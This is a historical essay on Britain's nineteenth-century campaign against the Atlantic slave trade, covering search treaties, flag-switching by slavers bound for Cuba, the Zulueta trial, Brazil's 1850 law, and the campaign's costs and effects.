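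Scholars disagree about how much the slave trade depended on Britain. Eltis thinks the British became more deeply involved after abolition than before it, as their trade with Brazil grew. Sherwood estimates that Britain made about 80 percent of the goods exchanged for captives on the African coast. But Kaufmann and Pape write that Britain gave up its market in these goods to American, French, Spanish and other merchants. They put the yearly cost to Britain at 0.55 percent of national income, though that figure covers the loss of both the slave trade itself and the market in goods.

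Both sides could be partly right. A Liverpool merchant who stopped shipping cloth to Africa lost business, while the Lancashire mill that made the cloth could still sell it to a merchant in Rio.

### Why Parliament did not ban the supplies

The committee refused to recommend a ban on selling goods to slave dealers. Traders used cotton cloth, rum, tobacco, guns and gunpowder to buy palm oil as well as people, often from the same African sellers. Witnesses suggested banning trade with people or places "principally" engaged in slaving, but the committee doubted that a jury could decide which ones fit that description. It also did not want to discourage merchants from the lawful trade that was supposed to replace slaving.

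It also expected that, unless every other country adopted the same rule, foreign ships would deliver the same goods and the ban would be "merely a transfer" to merchants less friendly to abolition. In 1807, Parliament had rejected a very similar argument about slave ships.

British capital may have made only a modest difference to the slave trade, since foreign merchants had money and goods of their own. Eltis's estimates imply that cutting off all British capital would have reduced the trade slightly less than the naval patrols did, and he thinks the patrols reduced it by less than a tenth.

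### The trial of Pedro de Zulueta

Abolitionists then tried to get a court to punish a supplier under the existing law. In 1839 the navy had captured a slaver sailing under Russian colours. Zulueta & Co. later bought her in Portsmouth for about £650 on behalf of Pedro Martinez & Co., a firm with houses in Cadiz and Havana. An Englishman named Jennings became her captain and, in place of the Spanish firm, her nominal owner. Defence lawyers explained that Spanish law did not let an Englishman command a Spanish-owned ship. Zulueta & Co. loaded the ship, now called the *Augusta*, with lawful goods at Liverpool and sent her to the Gallinas, but the navy seized her on the way.

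The attorney-general refused to prosecute, so Sir George Stephen, an abolitionist lawyer, brought the case himself. The Spectator's *Prosecution of Pedro de Zulueta on a Charge of Slave-Trading*, a hostile 1844 account, describes the case as an attempt to get from a jury what the committee had refused. Police arrested Pedro de Zulueta, the firm's junior partner, in August 1843. Much of the case against him came from what he had voluntarily told the committee a year earlier.

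At the trial in October, Mr Justice Maule told the jury that loading goods to buy captives was a crime under the 1824 Act, even if another ship was to carry the people away. The jury had to decide whether the *Augusta* was on a slaving venture and whether Zulueta knew it. The evidence on the first point looked strong, since naval witnesses said the Gallinas exported nothing except slaves. On the second, Maule remarked that Zulueta could have called his partners to swear that the firm had known nothing. Zulueta had instead called about two dozen character witnesses, including the banker Lionel de Rothschild and two Quakers. The jury acquitted him after an hour and a half and did not say which point it doubted.

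The case shows why it was easier to stop owners than suppliers. An owner who fitted out a slave ship left evidence in the shackles, the slave decks and a crew who could testify. A supplier's sale was a crime only if he knew the goods were meant for the slave trade. The threat of transportation could drive most people out of slaving, but merchants were likely to keep selling supplies to slavers unless Parliament banned such sales without requiring proof of what the merchant knew. Zulueta had asked the committee for a clearer law. He said that if he refused a suspicious order, another firm could lawfully send the same goods by way of Havana.

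Slavers were still buying ships in Britain in 1859. Gwyn, citing Eltis, describes a Spanish and Portuguese crew who travelled by train from London to Hartlepool that year to collect a newly built steamer. They sailed to West Africa by way of Cadiz, took on captives and landed them in Cuba. The steamer belonged to a Cuban company whose shares traded in Havana. In May 1862, according to Hansard, the foreign secretary still saw a difficulty in applying British law to a foreign slaver that fitted out in an English port. Brougham disagreed, telling the Lords that he had reread the 1811 Act and the later ones and saw no such difficulty.

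## The trade to Cuba: each treaty moved it to another flag

Cuba took in more captives after Spain banned the trade than before. Barcia Zequeira (2022), in *Caracterizando la trata ilegal en Cuba*, reports that slavers landed more than 500,000 Africans there between 1821 and 1866, or almost 11,000 a year. Between 1789 and 1820, when the trade was legal, the Cuban treasury recorded 162,001 arrivals, or about 5,000 a year. The comparison is rough because the treasury counted people from elsewhere in the Americas as well as Africa, and missed anyone importers hid to avoid the duty. But the illegal trade probably brought in about twice as many people a year as the legal one.

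During those decades Britain signed many treaties that let its navy stop foreign slave ships. It had to sign them one country at a time, so slavers bound for Cuba could switch to the flag of a country that had not yet signed one.

### Le Louis and the limits of British law

While Britain was at war with France, its navy had the legal right to stop and search neutral ships. Barcia Zequeira notes that between 1810 and 1817 the British captured fifty slave ships fitted out by Spaniards and Cubans, although Spanish law still allowed the trade. Peace in 1815 ended that right, and the case of the French brig *Le Louis* settled what the navy could do without it.

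The brig left Martinique in January 1816 for the coast of today's Liberia, where her crew bargained for twelve captives. On 11 March the British cutter *Queen Charlotte* tried to stop her. The French crew fought back, killing eight men and wounding twelve. The British took the brig to Sierra Leone, where a court condemned her, and the French side appealed to London.

According to the High Court of Admiralty's report of *Le Louis*, the captors' lawyers argued that France had already agreed with Britain to abolish the trade, so the brig was breaking her own country's law. They cited the *Amedie*, an American slaver that London judges had condemned in 1810, and said that no court should help claimants whose hands were "stained with blood". To prove the brig was a slaver, they pointed to her platforms, her irons, and her large stores of water and beans.

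The judge, Sir William Scott, ruled against them on 15 December 1817. He held that an Act of Parliament could not take away rights that foreigners had under the law of nations, and that in peacetime no country could search another's ships on the high seas without its consent. If France had banned the trade, it was up to France to enforce the ban. Because the search was unlawful, the crew had the right to resist it, so the killings were not piracy. Securing Europe, Fighting its enemies, a Utrecht University research project, cites the trial as an example of a clash between personal convictions and legal reasoning.

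After this, the navy could stop a foreign slave ship in peacetime only with permission from its flag state, the country whose flag it flew. A treaty could give this permission by granting a right of search, which let one country's warships stop and inspect another's merchant ships.

### One treaty at a time

*The treaty of 1817* (2009), a chapter on British diplomacy with Spain, says that abolitionists' chief aim in the spring of 1814 was a convention among the European powers to prohibit the slave trade. In 1815 the Congress of Vienna, which redrew the map of Europe after Napoleon's defeat, condemned the trade but did not ban it. Its declaration gave no country the power to search another's ships, so Britain negotiated with each government separately.

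The table shows when the navy gained two powers over ships under each of five flags. The right of search came first, and an equipment clause, which covered empty slavers, often took much longer.

| Flag | Search from | Seizure of empty slavers from |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1817 | 1835 |
| Portugal | 1817 (trade north of the equator) | 1839 (by British Act) |
| Netherlands | 1818 | 1823 |
| France | 1831 (suspended 1845) | 1833 (suspended 1845) |
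| United States | 1862 | 1862 |

Many of the treaties also set up courts called mixed commissions, which had judges from both countries and sat in pairs of places, such as Sierra Leone and Havana. They could condemn a ship and free the people on board. But Wills (2012), in *The Royal Navy and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade*, points out that they could not punish the owners or the crew, which only the slaver's own government could do. In Britain the threat of penal transportation had done a good deal to drive people out of the trade, and the mixed commissions could impose no comparable penalty.

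### The Spanish treaty of 1817

Spain signed its first search treaty in Madrid on 23 September 1817. Hansard's *Treaty between his Britannic Majesty and his Catholic Majesty* required Spanish subjects to stop buying captives north of the equator once both governments ratified it, and everywhere from 30 May 1820. Ships already at sea on that date had five more months to finish their voyages.

Britain paid Spain £400,000. The treaty called this full compensation for the slave ships Britain had already captured and the losses abolition would cause. Barcia Zequeira gives an estimate of two million pesos for the cargoes of the fifty ships taken since 1810. At about five pesos to the pound, that is also £400,000, so the payment covered little more than past seizures.

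Either navy could now stop the other country's merchant ships on reasonable suspicion that they were carrying captives illegally. The officer in charge had to be at least a lieutenant, and a government whose warship made an unlawful seizure had to pay for the damage. The mixed commissions were to decide each case within twenty days if possible, and nobody could appeal.

Two gaps in the treaty mattered most. A warship could not detain a slaver that had no captives on board, even if the crew had already laid the slave deck. And although the treaty outlawed slaving on behalf of Spanish subjects "under any flag whatsoever", it allowed searches only of British and Spanish ships. A Havana merchant who sent out a slaver with Portuguese papers was breaking the treaty, but it gave no warship the right to search the ship.

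British politicians expected much more of the treaty. In the Commons debate of 9 February 1818, recorded in Hansard, a speaker who welcomed it said that the efforts of all the other European powers had been "nugatory" while Spain's flag protected the trade. He said that no slave trade with the West Indies would be possible after May 1820.

### Why the ban failed in Cuba

Spain did very little to enforce its own ban. Moreno García (2003), in *La cuestión de la trata en el Trienio Liberal (1820-1823)*, finds that the parliament of 1820–1823 rejected measures against the trade because most Cuban and Spanish deputies opposed them. The absolute monarchy that replaced it in 1823 deferred to the planters. Brinkman (2017), in *The Reluctant Ally*, calls the Anglo-Spanish alliance against the trade "completely dysfunctional".

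The treaty applied to captures at sea. Once captives were ashore, Barcia Zequeira explains, the captain-general (Cuba's governor) and the colony's high court made the decisions. She describes a business that involved almost all of Cuban society. Merchants and planters made fortunes, and officials, soldiers, village priests and fishermen earned smaller sums.

*'No commercial activity leaves greater benefit'* (Sanjuan-Marroquin and Rodrigo-Alharilla, 2023) reconstructs the accounts of 17 slaving voyages from Havana between 1815 and 1830. They returned 84 percent on average within six to nine months, compared with about 10 percent for British voyages in the later eighteenth century. The average was 93 percent for the ten voyages of 1815–1820 and 72 percent for the seven from 1821 onwards. Although the sample is small, it suggests that the ban reduced profits somewhat but left them very high.

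Slavers ran a fairly low risk of capture. The navy caught only about 7 percent of Cuban slaving voyages from 1819 to 1845, though it caught 26 percent in 1822. Domingo del Monte, a Cuban slaveholder, told a British official that an owner who sent out five ships and lost four would lose money. By his figures, two safe arrivals were enough for a profit, and even in 1822 nearly three voyages out of four escaped capture.

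Prices in Cuba lead to the same conclusion. If the ban had made captives scarce, buyers should have paid more for them. The retail prices that Sanjuan-Marroquin and Rodrigo-Alharilla list for four years between 1815 and 1820 average 368 pesos, and those for 1821, 1829 and 1830 average 354. There is no price index to correct these figures for inflation, but they show no sign of a shortage. The steep rise in slave prices across the Americas that Gwyn reports came later.

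Spanish and Cuban merchants also had time to replace the British and Americans who left the trade after 1807. Two Cuban ships went to Africa in 1808 and came back with 262 and 106 captives. By 1816 Havana firms were setting up their own trading posts at Lagos and the Gallinas on the African coast. Sanjuan-Marroquin and Rodrigo-Alharilla write that the newcomers learned the business from the people leaving it.

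### The treaty of 1835 and the move to Portuguese papers

British officials saw that the first treaty had failed, and in June 1835 they got Spain to sign a stricter one. Under the old rules, a slaver could wait off the African coast with an empty hold until the patrol had gone. Some captains who saw a warship coming threw their captives into the sea, because a court could not condemn the ship without captives aboard. The new equipment clause removed that motive. Shackles, gratings over the hatches, and far more water casks and food than a crew needed were now enough to condemn a ship. The captors of *Le Louis* had relied on the same kind of evidence.

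The treaty also required the authorities to break up condemned ships and sell them in pieces, since slavers had been buying them back at auction. Barcia Zequeira finds that some ships were not broken up and returned to the trade. Spain also agreed to pass a law within two months of ratification that would severely punish its subjects for slaving. Sugar and coffee planters lobbied against the law, and the government took ten years to pass it, until March 1845.

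Owners in Havana could avoid the new treaty by giving up the Spanish flag. The navy had a limited right to search Portuguese ships but could not seize an empty one. An essay published by the University of Miami calls the Portuguese flag a "great commodity" for slavers and says the well-known trader Joze Mazorra supplied shipowners with Portuguese papers. Barcia Zequeira writes that ships often carried several flags and used whichever suited the occasion.

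British officials in Havana kept lists of the ships that left for the African coast, and *Blind Justice* (Sparks 2017) gives their figures. In 1838, three years after Spain accepted the equipment clause, 41 of the 71 ships were Portuguese and 20 were American. At most ten were Spanish, although Havana was a Spanish port and Spaniards or Cubans owned much of the business.

Portugal would not agree to a stricter treaty, so in August 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships, whether or not they had slaves aboard, and bring them before British courts. Britain argued that Portugal had broken its earlier promises, while Portugal's defenders called the law a usurpation. In 1842 Portugal signed a new treaty that included effective penalties.

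The courts also learned to look beyond a ship's papers when deciding her nationality. Doherty's *Mixed Court report on seized 'Eliza Davidson'* explains that a court in Sierra Leone condemned a brig as Spanish because her owner was Spanish and the witnesses admitted that she was on a Spanish course of trade. The colony's police court then committed three of her crew, who were English, for trial as slave traders. Her Majesty's Commissioners' *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1839* lists 38 Spanish, 13 Portuguese and 11 Brazilian cases, and the judges condemned all but two of the ships. But the courts could only question the papers of ships that the navy had the right to stop, and it had no right to stop American ships.

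Slavers had already begun to move to the American flag. In 1839, 23 of the 59 ships that left Havana for Africa were American, or 39 percent, up from 28 percent the year before. The Portuguese share fell from 58 to 44 percent. The British Act came too late in the year to explain much of this, though slavers may have expected it.

### Why France withdrew its consent

France had banned the slave trade by 1818, and in 1831 it agreed to mutual search in a defined area off West Africa. French courts would try French ships that the British caught. An equipment clause followed in 1833. In December 1841 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed a treaty that would have widened the search area.

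But the French public was angry that British warships were stopping French merchant ships. The French government did not ratify the new treaty, and in 1845 Britain had to agree to suspend the old one. Both countries kept squadrons on the coast, each policing ships under its own flag. Kaufmann and Pape consider the quarrel the campaign's most serious harm to British security, because it helped to ruin the alliance with France and pushed Britain towards Russia. They argue that this encouraged the tsar to take the risks that led to the Crimean War.

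Britain's loss of the right to search French ships did little to help slavers. The SlaveVoyages estimates show no captives leaving Africa under the French flag after 1850. By then France was enforcing its own law, so Britain didn't need to search French ships. France had also freed the slaves in its colonies in 1848, which removed the market that French slavers had supplied.

### Why the United States refused

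The American ban on slave imports took effect in 1808, and in 1820 Congress made slave trading piracy, punishable by death. Sparks calls the American laws the toughest in the world. But only American warships could stop a ship flying the American flag, and there were usually few of them on the African coast.

Americans had a recent reason to object to British searches, because before the War of 1812 British warships had regularly stopped American merchant ships and forced sailors into the Royal Navy. In 1824 the two governments negotiated a convention on mutual search, but it never took effect. According to Sparks, one newspaper warned that Britain would again take American sailors "under the pretext of the search for slaves", and another called the idea humiliating. According to Kaufmann and Pape, Americans, like the French, also suspected Britain of using the slave trade as an excuse to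 control the seas.

The navy sometimes stopped American ships anyway. In October 1839 a Lieutenant Seagram detained the *Douglas*, a brig from Duxbury in Massachusetts, because he thought her cargo was meant for the slave trade. He then released her with a certificate admitting what he had done. Papers printed by the US Congress include an American diplomatic protest over the seizure. By 1841 disputes like this had led to a war scare. A treaty in 1842 eased the tension by requiring the United States to keep its own squadron off West Africa, but it gave Britain no right to search American ships.

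American courts could not stop the trade. In the early 1850s the New York Times complained that ships left New York for the slave trade to Cuba almost every month. To convict someone, prosecutors had to show that an American owned at least part of the ship or that the accused was American. Owners avoided this by staging a sham sale to a foreigner and hiring a foreign captain, usually a Portuguese. In one trial the defence rested on the claim that the captain was a German who had never become a US citizen.

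The *Jasper* was one of the ships that left New York in those years. Barcia Zequeira found that her captain, Samuel Young, had a crew of six Americans and three Britons. The ship loaded captives at Elmina, in today's Ghana, and in April 1853 landed 296 of them on the coast of western Cuba.

### How much of the trade was American

By SlaveVoyages estimates, American ships carried only 1,850 captives in 1826–1850 and 476 in 1851–1866. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the Havana lists, which record 43 American ships leaving for Africa in 1838 and 1839 alone. Ships bound for Cuba carried an average of 318 captives in 1821–1840, according to Sanjuan-Marroquin and Rodrigo-Alharilla. At that rate, 43 ships would have carried more than 13,000 people, seven times the estimate for all of 1826–1850.

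Some of the 43 probably carried trade goods and never took on captives, since slavers were sending their supplies in separate ships by then. Others were American only on the way out. An owner could "sell" the ship on the African coast and load captives under another flag, so the database might correctly record the flag at loading and still miss the American part of the voyage. Later British records do include American ships carrying captives. The *Correspondence with the British Commissioners* for 1858–59 lists the *Panchita*, which escaped under American colours with captives, and reports a similar escape by the *J. W. Reid*.

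Sparks concludes that the database, which lists 194 voyages under the American flag between 1808 and 1861, "grossly underestimates" the part played by American ships, crews and capital. Eltis, one of its editors, accepts that Americans owned a considerable number of the later voyages to Cuba and Brazil, but says ownership is hard to establish after 1835.

Marques (*The United States and the Transatlantic Slave Trade to the Americas, 1776-1867*, 2013) agrees that Americans were deeply involved, but mostly as employees. By the 1850s they were supplying flags, papers and captains to the big Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish slave traders, and only a few had a share in the voyages. On this view, the database is most misleading about ships and crews, and probably less so about capital, because most of the money came from elsewhere.

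### How many people reached Cuba each year

The trade to Cuba rose and fell sharply. British officials in Havana recorded every landing they heard of and added a third for those they had missed. They estimated that about 25,000 captives a year were arriving around 1840. Their estimate for 1849 was 8,700, up from the years before, and for 1853 it was 12,500, the highest in eleven years.

These are guesses about a secret trade, but the low point in the 1840s fits what is known about enforcement. Gerónimo Valdés, captain-general at the start of the decade, opposed the trade, and Spain passed its penal law in 1845. His successors were less strict. James Kennedy, a British commissioner in Havana, believed so many captives could not have landed in 1849 without the captain-general's knowledge. He suspected the captain-general had no choice but to allow the landings, because Spain's queen mother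 was investing in slaving voyages.

### The end of the Cuban trade

The United States changed its policy during the Civil War. Voters had elected a Republican government whose platform called for immediate action against American slaving, and most slave states had left the Union. On 21 February 1862 the authorities in New York hanged Nathaniel Gordon, an American captain whom US officers had caught off Africa in 1860 with 897 captives on his ship, after Lincoln refused to pardon him. No one else was ever executed for slave trading, according to Marques. A few years earlier another convicted captain had received a fine and two years in prison, and President Buchanan had pardoned him.

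In April 1862 the United States signed a treaty with Britain that let each country's navy search the other's merchant ships and set up mixed commissions in New York, Sierra Leone and the Cape of Good Hope. Slave traders had lost the last important flag that the British navy could not search. In 1864 the commission in Sierra Leone judged its last slave ship. That year the navy also captured the *America*, a slave ship belonging to a merchant house in Cadiz. The loss bankrupted the house, and the Banco de Cádiz, which had lent it money, went into liquidation. The last transatlantic slave ship probably reached Cuba in 1867.

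Historians give different reasons for the end of the trade. Kaufmann and Pape say that Cuba began to enforce its ban in 1867 because Britain coerced it, and they credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the Atlantic trade. Wills gives more weight to changes in public opinion about enforcing the law, and considers the American treaty of 1862 decisive. Marques also sees the Civil War as central.

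The dates support Wills and Marques on Cuba. Britain had pressed Spain hard since 1817, and the two countries had a war scare in 1853, yet the trade continued. It ended within about five years of the American treaty. But Britain had asked the United States for a right of search for decades and had a navy on the coast ready to use it. By 1862 it had also closed the trade to Brazil, so Cuba was the only large market left. The American decision probably ended the trade to Cuba, but it could make so much difference because of the treaties Britain had already signed with other countries.

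## The trade to Brazil and how it was ended in 1850

Brazil bought far more captives than Cuba, and its trade ended much more abruptly. The British Foreign Office estimated how many people slavers landed there each year (rounded to the nearest thousand, except for 1852):

| 1845 | 1846 | 1847 | 1848 | 1849 | 1850 | 1851 | 1852 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 50,000 | 56,000 | 60,000 | 54,000 | 23,000 | 3,000 | 700 |

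These figures are inexact because the trade was illegal, but no plausible error would make the decline gradual. Brazil had already banned the import of captives in 1831, so the question is why the ban failed for nineteen years and then worked within two.

### From the Portuguese treaties to the law of 1831

After Britain's 1807 ban, Brazil remained Portuguese until 1822, and for much of that time the Portuguese government was in Rio de Janeiro. Britain had helped the royal court escape there when Napoleon threatened Lisbon in 1807. In 1810 the prince regent promised to abolish the slave trade gradually and limited his subjects to buying captives in Portugal's African territories. The British navy seized Portuguese slave ships that it thought had broken these terms, and in 1815 Britain agreed to pay £300,000 for ships it had taken.

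That year Portugal gave up the slave trade north of the equator, and in 1817 it let British warships search its ships there. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (MacMillan, 2012) points out that Britain got no more than this even from a government it had rescued. Most of Brazil's captives came from Angola, south of the equator, where the treaties changed nothing.

Brazil's independence gave Britain a second chance to end the trade, because the new empire wanted recognition. Brazil agreed to the treaty of November 1826 in return, according to the historian Leslie Bethell's *The decline and fall of slavery in Brazil (1850–88)*. The treaty made the trade illegal three years after ratification, in March 1830. From then on, slave trading by a Brazilian would be "deemed and treated as piracy", a phrase that mattered a great deal later. Slavers rushed to land captives before the deadline.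 On 7 November 1831 Brazil passed its own law, which banned the import of slaves and declared free any African landed from that day.

Almost nobody enforced the law. In *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil*, Graden cites an estimate that traders landed 718,000 people between its passage and 1851, or about 37,000 a year. European demand for coffee, sugar and cotton was booming, and planters had few other workers. Slave traders could afford to pay off provincial governors, police, judges, juries, customs officers and people who lived near the landing beaches. In 1836 the president of the province of Bahia complained to his assembly that the courts had not punished a single person for slave trading.

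The central government was also too weak to overrule local interests. Five major provincial revolts broke out between 1832 and 1838, and in the northern province of Pará perhaps a fifth of the population died in six years of fighting. Reforms in 1834 handed power to the provinces, where merchants and planters came to control the militias. In 1837 the Marquês de Barbacena proposed that the state try harder to catch slave ships but stop treating it as a crime to buy captives once they were ashore. Neither the planters' deputies nor the few abolitionists liked this compromise.

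### The Aberdeen Act

Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, lost patience with treaties in the late 1830s. Under the Act of 1839, the navy seized Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's consent, which affected the Brazilian trade as well as the Cuban one. In 1840 Captain Denman blockaded the Gallinas, where he captured fifteen vessels, freed 800 people and destroyed eight barracoons, the sheds in which dealers held captives. MacMillan reports that the Brazilian trade fell significantly between mid-1839 and mid-1842.

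Lawyers then undid much of this. In May 1842 the government's law officers withdrew their support for destroying barracoons without an agreement with the local ruler. One of the dealers sued Denman for damages. Denman won, but the case took six years and discouraged other officers. By July 1844 captains had orders not to seize ships in Brazilian or West African waters unless the local authorities agreed.

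The navy's remaining powers over Brazilian ships rested on the 1817 treaty, whose search rights expired in 1845. Lord Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, turned to the piracy clause in the 1826 treaty. Any country may seize pirates on the high seas and try them in its own courts, so he reasoned that if Brazil had agreed that slave trading was piracy, Britain needed no further consent and the judgment in *Le Louis* was no obstacle.

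The argument was flawed because Brazil had never passed a law that made slave trading piracy, and its executive could not create a crime by signing a treaty. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, replied that Brazil's acknowledgement in the treaty was enough. Aberdeen had been confident that the law officers would give "such an opinion as we desire", and they did. After Parliament passed the Act in 1845, they indicated that they doubted its validity, but it still allowed British admiralty courts to condemn Brazilian slave ships.

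The trade kept growing even though the navy captured more ships. Owners sent out fast ships, used old slow ones as decoys, pooled their losses, insured against capture and sailed under the American flag. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament after Wilberforce, had warned of this, quoting a customs officers' axiom that no one could suppress smuggling that made a profit of more than 30 percent.

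Parliament also increased demand for the planters' sugar. In 1846 it began to equalise the duties on sugar from British colonies and from foreign countries, which made slave-grown sugar cheaper in Britain. Absell, in *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*, finds that British consumers gained considerably from more intensive trade with the slave economies. The Foreign Office's estimate of arrivals in Brazil more than doubled that year. The Act can't explain all of the increase, since it passed only in August and many of the captives went to coffee plantations. But British consumers were now raising demand for what the captives produced while Britain paid its navy to restrict the supply of captives.

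### 1850

Palmerston returned to the Foreign Office in 1846. By 1849 he had more ships to use against slavers, because Britain no longer needed them to blockade Buenos Aires. A well-placed informant in Brazil was also sending regular intelligence. In 1850 the British government let the navy pursue slavers into Brazil's territorial waters and ports, which Bethell calls a "blatant violation of Brazilian sovereignty". By June, warships were visiting harbours and sending parties ashore. At Paranaguá, in the south, a Brazilian fort and a British warship fired on each other.

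Rumours spread of a general blockade or even war. On 8 July most members of the Chamber of Deputies favoured strong resistance. Three days later the Council of State, a body of senior advisers, met under the emperor, Pedro II, and concluded that a long conflict with Britain would be disastrous. The government introduced a new law, which passed in September.

The law of 1850 treated importing captives as piracy, and naval judges instead of local juries tried the people who shipped and landed them. Planters who bought captives were still tried in the ordinary courts. The state could therefore prosecute a fairly small number of traders and leave thousands of landowners alone, much as Barbacena had wanted in 1837. Planters also kept the people they had bought since 1831, although Brazilian law had declared those people free. A law in 1871 settled the question of their freedom in the owners' favour.

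When British carriers left the trade, it moved to ships under other flags, but when Brazilian buyers left, it didn't move to other markets in the same way. British officials' estimates of arrivals in Cuba, the only large market left, rose by just 3,800 between 1849 and 1853, while arrivals in Brazil fell by more than 50,000. In the SlaveVoyages estimates, Spanish ships took on about 13,500 captives a year in 1851–1866, down from 16,000 a year in the previous quarter-century.

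Slavery in Brazil lasted until 1888, but it shrank without new captives. Planters in the coffee provinces bought people from the north and north-east instead, at first about 5,000 or 6,000 a year. Deaths outnumbered births, and the slave population fell from between two and two and a half million in the middle of the century to 1.5 million by the census of 1872.

### Why Brazil acted

People began arguing at once over who deserved credit for ending the trade, and they took the side that suited them. British ministers and Brazil's Liberal opposition said British pressure had ended it. Brazil's Conservative government said it had acted on its own initiative, and British critics of the naval patrols agreed.

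The case that British force ended the trade rests mainly on timing. Brazil had ignored its own law against the trade for nineteen years, then changed course within weeks of British warships entering its harbours. Bethell considers the decision to enter the ports "largely responsible" for the new law and its enforcement. Needell (2001), in *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850*, gives much more weight to Brazilian politics but also accepts that British pressure was central.

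The historian Niall Ferguson, quoted by MacMillan, goes further, writing that to make Brazil follow Britain's example the British "simply sent a gunboat". That doesn't explain why Palmerston's earlier campaign had reduced the trade only temporarily. It also overrates what ships could do, because the navy could not police thousands of miles of beaches for ever, and only the Brazilian government could arrest traders on land. MacMillan thinks the British were partly bluffing after Paranaguá, since the clash had alarmed the navy's own officers.

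By 1850 the Brazilian government was much stronger than it had been in the 1830s. After 1837 the Conservatives took power back from the provinces and restored the Council of State, and in 1848–49 a Conservative ministry put down the last provincial revolt. Brazil had also refused to renew its commercial treaty with Britain, so it could set its own tariffs. These brought in about half of its revenue and helped pay for a navy that could patrol against slavers.

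A fight with Britain would have put all this at risk. The Council expected it to paralyse commerce, cut revenue and perhaps set off new disorder, just as Brazil was preparing for a war with Argentina. Needell concludes that the Conservatives "chose their state over their long-term access to slave labour". He thinks a Liberal government in the same position would have protested, failed to act and ended up in armed conflict. Nobody can test that, but the Liberals did govern from 1844 to 1848 without stopping the trade.

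There is also some evidence that Brazil had begun to move first. Both Bethell and Needell cite an internal memorandum in which Eusébio de Queiroz, the justice minister, authorised police action against local traders before the British stepped up their campaign in January 1850. But the government had close ties to planters and merchants and publicly defended slavery, so an early police operation doesn't prove that it would have carried the policy through without pressure from British warships.

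Debt probably made the decision easier. Planters bought captives on long credit, and by the late 1840s many owed large sums to Portuguese traders, whom Brazilians regarded as foreigners. Paulino de Sousa, the foreign minister, told the deputies that the traders made most of the profit anyway and that planters would have to adapt. Resentment of creditors helps explain why a planters' government could turn on the traders, but it doesn't explain the timing well, because planters kept buying captives at close to record levels until 1849.

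Graden argues for a different cause, fear of slave revolt. In January 1835 about 600 African slaves and freedmen, many of them Muslims, rose in Salvador, the capital of Bahia. They fought for three hours against a force of perhaps 1,500, and at least 70 of the rebels died. That May the provincial assembly asked the national parliament to end the trade from Africa because it kept adding to the number and boldness of potential rebels. In February 1848 the police in Pelotas, in the far south, uncovered a plan for a revolt that they believed involved 1,500 slaves on six estates, and found 200 muskets. Graden also argues that the British squadron's appearance on the coast encouraged the enslaved to resist.

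Needell replies that slaveholders can't have been very frightened of Africans if they bought them so eagerly. Between 1838 and 1849 Brazilians bought more captives a year than at any other time, and traders landed about a thousand near Salvador within days of the 1835 revolt. Graden answers that planters put the current year's harvest ahead of a danger that might never come, which is plausible. But if fear did not stop them buying for fifteen years, something else had to change in 1850. The Council of State's own reasoning connected the two explanations, since one of its worries was that a conflict with Britain might encourage the slaves to revolt. Other historians have pointed to yellow fever, an explanation Needell also questions.

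On this evidence, Brazil acted when it did because of British force, and the law's success depended on the strength of the Brazilian state. Spain had also signed treaties under British pressure, but its officials in Cuba had much less reason to enforce them.

### What the patrols achieved

*The long campaign*, a paper by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, tries to measure the effects of the patrols and the Brazilian law separately. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), it uses newly collected archival data on the growth of the patrols to compare the effect of enforcement at sea with that of changes in demand. The navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. At the peak, in the late 1840s and early 1850s, more than 14 percent of the fleet was on anti-slavery duty. Even so, the patrols reduced the trade modestly at best.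 The large fall came with Brazil's law, when nearly 80 percent of transatlantic slaving voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags.

Older estimates are similar. The naval historian Christopher Lloyd, whom MacMillan cites, thought the navy stopped only about 10 percent of the traffic. Eltis put the reduction at less than 10 percent. Gwyn's totals imply that the navy freed less than 6 percent of the people shipped. That share doesn't count voyages that patrols deterred, but none of these figures suggests that patrols alone could have ended the trade.

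The navy's effect was larger than these percentages because its patrols also influenced Brazilian law. Marginal Revolution notes that seizures under the Aberdeen Act put pressure on Brazil and helped to spur the law of 1850. Although the squadron could not close the African coast, it was very effective as a threat to Brazilian ports.

### What the campaign cost

Many writers repeat that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income every year for sixty years. The figure comes from Kaufmann and Pape, who break it down as follows:

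| Source of loss, 1808–1867 | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Sugar-carrying trade | 0.23 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to planters for emancipation | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenues | 0.08 |
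| Patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |

They give the total as 1.78 percent, although the eight lines add up to 1.95. On either total, the effort to stop other countries' slavers accounts for less than 3 percent of the cost. Nearly all the rest is business Britain gave up, or higher prices it paid, because it banned its own slave trade in 1807 and freed its slaves after 1833.

The estimate for enforcement may be too low. The naval historian Anthony Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, puts the cost of the West Africa Squadron alone at almost £40 million, or about £670,000 a year. Kaufmann and Pape's figures for the national debt imply a national income of around £355 million in the early 1830s, so the squadron would have cost nearly 0.2 percent of national income a year, and less in later decades as the economy grew. Even at 0.2 percent, the patrols would be a small part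 of the total cost.

Kaufmann and Pape count about 5,000 British deaths in the campaign, including soldiers in West African garrisons, members of inland expeditions and officials of the mixed courts. Most died of disease. The squadron itself lost around 2,000 men from all causes between 1825 and 1865, according to Full Fact's *Royal Navy sailors died while preventing the slave trade*, which rejects popular claims of 17,000 or more.

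People at the time argued about the death rate. Ministers told the Lords that it had fallen from 5 percent in 1845 to about 2 percent by 1847. The historian Philip Curtin later put the average closer to 20 percent.

### Why Britain kept going

By 1850 many British politicians wanted to stop the naval patrols against the slave trade. William Hutt, a free-trade MP, had chaired a Commons committee that recommended withdrawing the squadron, and that year he moved to end the patrols and the treaties behind them. He lost by 232 votes to 154, but with twice the support he had won in 1848. Palmerston and Lord John Russell, the prime minister, had threatened to resign if the motion passed. If the Brazilians had held out for another year or two, Britain might have given up first.

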